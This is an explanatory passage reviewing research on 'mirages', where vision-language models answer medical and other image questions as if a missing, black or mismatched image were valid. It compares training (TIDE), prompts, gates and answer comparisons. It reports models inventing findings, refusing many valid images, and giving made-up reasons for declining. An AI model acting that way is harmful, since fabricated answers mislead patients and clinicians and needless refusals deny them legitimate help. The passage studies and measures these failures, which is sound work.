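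An unnecessary refusal is a nuisance for a patient who can send the X-ray again, but 210 of them could make the system pointless for a clinic that has to send every refusal to a radiologist. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9 percent, but it declined 44 percent of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 53 to 36 percent.

Most of the variation between seeds seems to come from how readily each version declines. Both trained refusals begin with the same token, so Ahmed and colleagues could make the model more or less willing to decline by adding a number to that token's score at the start of the reply. They adjusted the seed 0 and seed 2 versions until each declined at most 10 percent of valid images in a separate set of 500 questions. This changed the mirage rate from 14.1 to 11.9 percent for seed 0 and from 6.0 to 10.3 percent for seed 2.

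A developer can therefore choose the balance after training, but has to give up something either way. At that setting, both versions still produced mirages for more than a quarter of the wrong images from the same domain.

*ECG Mirage* (2026) more directly addresses wrong images of the right kind. It describes models that use health records and a picture of a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG) to predict whether the patient will need intensive care. A model can do better with an ECG than without one, yet do about as well with another patient's ECG as with the right one. The remedy is to train the model to favour the correct outcome more strongly when it has the patient's own ECG than when it has someone else's. This raised accuracy with the right ECG and widened the gap between results with right and wrong ones. The training makes the model depend more on the individual recording, but doesn't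 teach it to report a mix-up.

### Which training examples made the difference

Ahmed and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of examples, using only the second stage. They tested each version on the same 500 questions.

| Training examples | Mirages, all invalid images | Black | Same domain | Other domain | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
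| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and black | 61.1% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 6.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The model trained on valid and black images recognized every black image, but when a question about a fracture came with a street scene, it answered almost as if the image were valid. It had learned to detect blackness, which doesn't require comparing the image with the question. Training on wrong images generalized better, cutting mirages on black images to 22 percent even though the training data included no black images.

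The unanswerable questions were a control to test whether the model only needed practice in refusing. They came with valid images and had the same refusal as their target, but the mirage rate was still 77.3 percent. That is higher than before any training but lower than after training on valid images alone, so practice in refusing may have helped a little. The model could learn those refusals from the questions without checking the image for problems.

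Two randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as one from the same domain and one from another, with a mirage rate of 5.8 percent. The wording of the refusal made little difference.

The first stage seems to contribute much less than the second. By itself, it raised the mirage rate. With seed 2, the second stage alone gave a mirage rate of 6.1 percent, with 22 percent of valid images declined, and the two stages together gave 6.0 percent, with 29 percent declined. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the second stage alone on the other nine models, so the first may help some of them.

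Their theory also supports the first stage less than it might appear. They prove that a model that ignores images can't minimize a combined loss that rewards it for picking out the right image, but the proof covers a different score:

log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question, blank)

This score measures how much an image raises the probability of the answer. The blank-image term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the loss compares them, and training never affects how the model responds to a blank image. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with this score, it still produced mirages nearly as often as the original.

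### Instructions and gates

A developer who can't retrain a model can change the prompt or add a gate, a separate check that rejects suspicious inputs before they reach the model. The figures below are all for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 500 questions. A different judge scored correctness here, so the last column isn't comparable with the earlier table.

| Method | Mirages on invalid images | Valid images declined | Correct on valid images |
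|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Instruction to abstain when necessary | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Asking first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |
| SigLIP gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Hidden-state gate | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| TIDE, both stages, seed 2 | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| TIDE, second stage only, seed 2 | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

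Instructing the model to abstain prevents most mirages but has a bigger downside than training does. Asking the model first whether the image supports the question prevents nearly all of them, mainly because the model then rejects most images, including good ones.

The instruction to answer directly doubled the original model's mirage rate but raised that of the seed 0 version of TIDE only from 13.9 to 15.6 percent. Telling the original model to base its statements on the visual evidence lowered its rate to 31.2 percent, but Asadi and colleagues found that this wording increased mirages in most of the models they tested. Their test included no image, so the instruction may help only when the model is given one, even if it is a black square.

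The simplest outside check is ordinary software that confirms that a file arrived and can be decoded. It would catch the failed X-ray upload every time and would take almost no computation. A false claim in the prompt that an image is attached wouldn't affect the result. But the check would accept a black square or a holiday photograph in place of the X-ray.

Simple measurements of the pixels can catch many blank images. Miah and colleagues measure how much the grey levels vary across the image, how much that variation differs between patches, and whether the pattern looks like random noise. These measurements don't take the question into account, so they can't catch a sharp image that shows the wrong thing.

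A gate has to compare the image with the question to catch wrong images. It can do this with SigLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors that lie close together when the image and text match, and reject any pair whose similarity falls below a threshold. On the 1,000 test questions, SigLIP's score separated valid images from black ones with an AUROC of 0.99 and from images of another domain with 0.96, but from wrong images of the same domain with only 0.82. For example, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" matches every chest X-ray fairly well. Hospital software could check for another patient's X-ray by comparing the patient number stored with the file against the patient's record, but a model that receives only pixels can't.

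The SigLIP gate works with any model, including closed ones, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it prevented mirages as well as TIDE did. It gave fewer correct answers because a gate can only withhold answers, while training can also improve them. It also protects some models less well, since the model may produce a mirage for any bad image the gate lets through. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two at equal rates of false abstention on 13 of their 15 runs. TIDE had fewer mirages in nine, the gate in one, and the other three showed no clear difference.

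Miah and colleagues developed a gate that follows the match through the layers of CLIP, a similar model. At each layer it finds the ten image patches that best fit the question and averages their similarity. It then computes

score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

where the final match compares the whole image with the question, the late match averages the patch similarities over the later half of the layers, the gain is how much higher that is than the average over the earlier half, and the slope is the trend from layer to layer. If an image is relevant, its best patches should match the question more closely in later layers.

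Miah and colleagues report a mirage rate of 7.5 percent for this gate, down from between 57.3 and 75.0 percent for 14 models without it. These figures can't be compared directly with TIDE's because they are percentages of all inputs, including the quarter that are valid. A system that answered everything would therefore have a mirage rate of 75 percent. The gate lets through 10 percent of the invalid inputs. It also correctly classifies only 83.5 percent of inputs as related, unrelated or blank.

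A hidden-state gate is a probe on the model's activations, so it requires access to the model's weights. The one in the table prevented slightly more mirages than SigLIP but declined many more valid images. Ahmed and colleagues adapted the method from *Mirage Probes* as a gate, and it also did worse than training.

Even when a gate is right to reject an image, the model may give the user a wrong reason for the rejection. He and Chen tested a gate based on the first-token probe from Zhao and colleagues. When the gate judged a question unanswerable, it made a small Qwen model begin its reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and continue from there. The system made the right choice between answering and declining 81 percent of the time, but only 26 percent of its replies were correct in content, which for unanswerable questions meant giving a valid reason. A fixed message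 such as "This image may not match your question" would be safer than an explanation the model makes up.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Another check is to ask the model the same question with and without the image. If the answers are the same, the image probably didn't influence them. O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into *MARCUS*, a system for diagnosing heart disease. Three expert models interpret electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance images, and a coordinating program combines their answers. According to Asadi and colleagues, the program also compares each expert model's answer with the answers it gives when the question is rephrased and when the image is removed. On their own, the expert models produced mirages about as often as the leading commercial models, but the complete system produced none.

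The system was right on 70 percent of cases that combined several kinds of heart data, compared with 22 to 28 percent for leading general models, so it evidently didn't reach zero by refusing everything. The comparison may not explain all of the reduction, because the program also checks one kind of data against another.

After a failed upload, both runs receive the same question and no image, so their answers should match and reveal the problem. But answers can differ by chance. Gemini 3 Pro gave many different diagnoses for the same nonexistent scan. If one run returned "melanoma" and the other "normal", a program comparing them might wrongly attribute the difference to an image. To avoid this, it would have to run each version several times and compare how often each answer appears, which multiplies the cost of running the check.

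The comparison also raises false alarms, because a model may read an X-ray correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without one. It would usually fail to catch an X-ray from the wrong patient, because that X-ray does influence the answer. *ECG Mirage* tests models by swapping in other patients' images, but a hospital can't use that method to determine which of two X-rays belongs to the patient.

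### Did the training reveal monitoring or create it?

A model that reports bad images after training may have already been monitoring for them and learned only to report them, or it may have learned the monitoring too. Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence on this by training linear probes to separate valid from invalid images using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations just before it replies. In the original model, the probe on the best of six layers had an AUROC of 0.83, so a usable signal was present before any training.

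The first stage of TIDE strengthened that signal to 0.91, but the mirage rate rose from 44.7 to 75.9 percent. The second stage alone strengthened it about as much, to 0.93, and the rate fell to 6.1 percent. So a weak signal can't be the main reason for the mirages. The second stage seems to have taught the model to use the signal in its answers, as monitoring requires.

Training with unanswerable questions should have helped much more if the original model had already been monitoring its images and had only lacked practice in refusing. The model also seems unlikely to have a single monitor for all bad images, because learning to report black images barely helped it report wrong ones. Neither result is conclusive, because a model can detect other problems with its input and still learn to refuse only in response to the cue it was trained on.

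Results on blurred images suggest that the training generalized beyond the faults it covered, since none of the training images had been deliberately blurred. When Ahmed and colleagues heavily blurred valid images, the original model declined 27 percent of them. The version trained with the second stage declined 75 percent, up from 22 percent without blur. The original answered roughly half of the questions about blurred images wrongly, compared with about a tenth for the trained version. The trained version also gave fewer correct answers, 15 percent compared with the original's 23 percent, so some of the change is greater caution.

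He and Chen trained a model to turn its internal signal into a decision. Before its reasoning, the model writes a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable", and a small classifier reads the model's activations. The system decides by averaging the probabilities from the token and the classifier, and the model is trained to write a reply that matches the decision. On their own test, the smaller Qwen model chose correctly between answering and declining 86.3 percent of the time, up from 56.7 percent, and the larger one 88.7 percent, up from 59.3. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions barely changed. For the larger model, adding the classifier did not improve on using the token alone.

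On two benchmarks with other kinds of unanswerable question, the smaller model was right only 57 and 55 percent of the time, a few points better than before training. Training seems to have connected the model's answers to a signal for the kinds of missing evidence in the training set. If it had brought out a general ability to recognize unanswerable questions, the gains on these benchmarks should have been larger.

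Researchers could test this more directly with steering. They could find the direction that separates valid from invalid images in the original model, train the model with TIDE, and then remove that direction from the trained model's activations. If the trained model stopped reporting invalid images but still answered questions about valid ones, its reports would depend on a signal that existed before training. If it kept reporting invalid images, it would probably have learned a new way to detect them.
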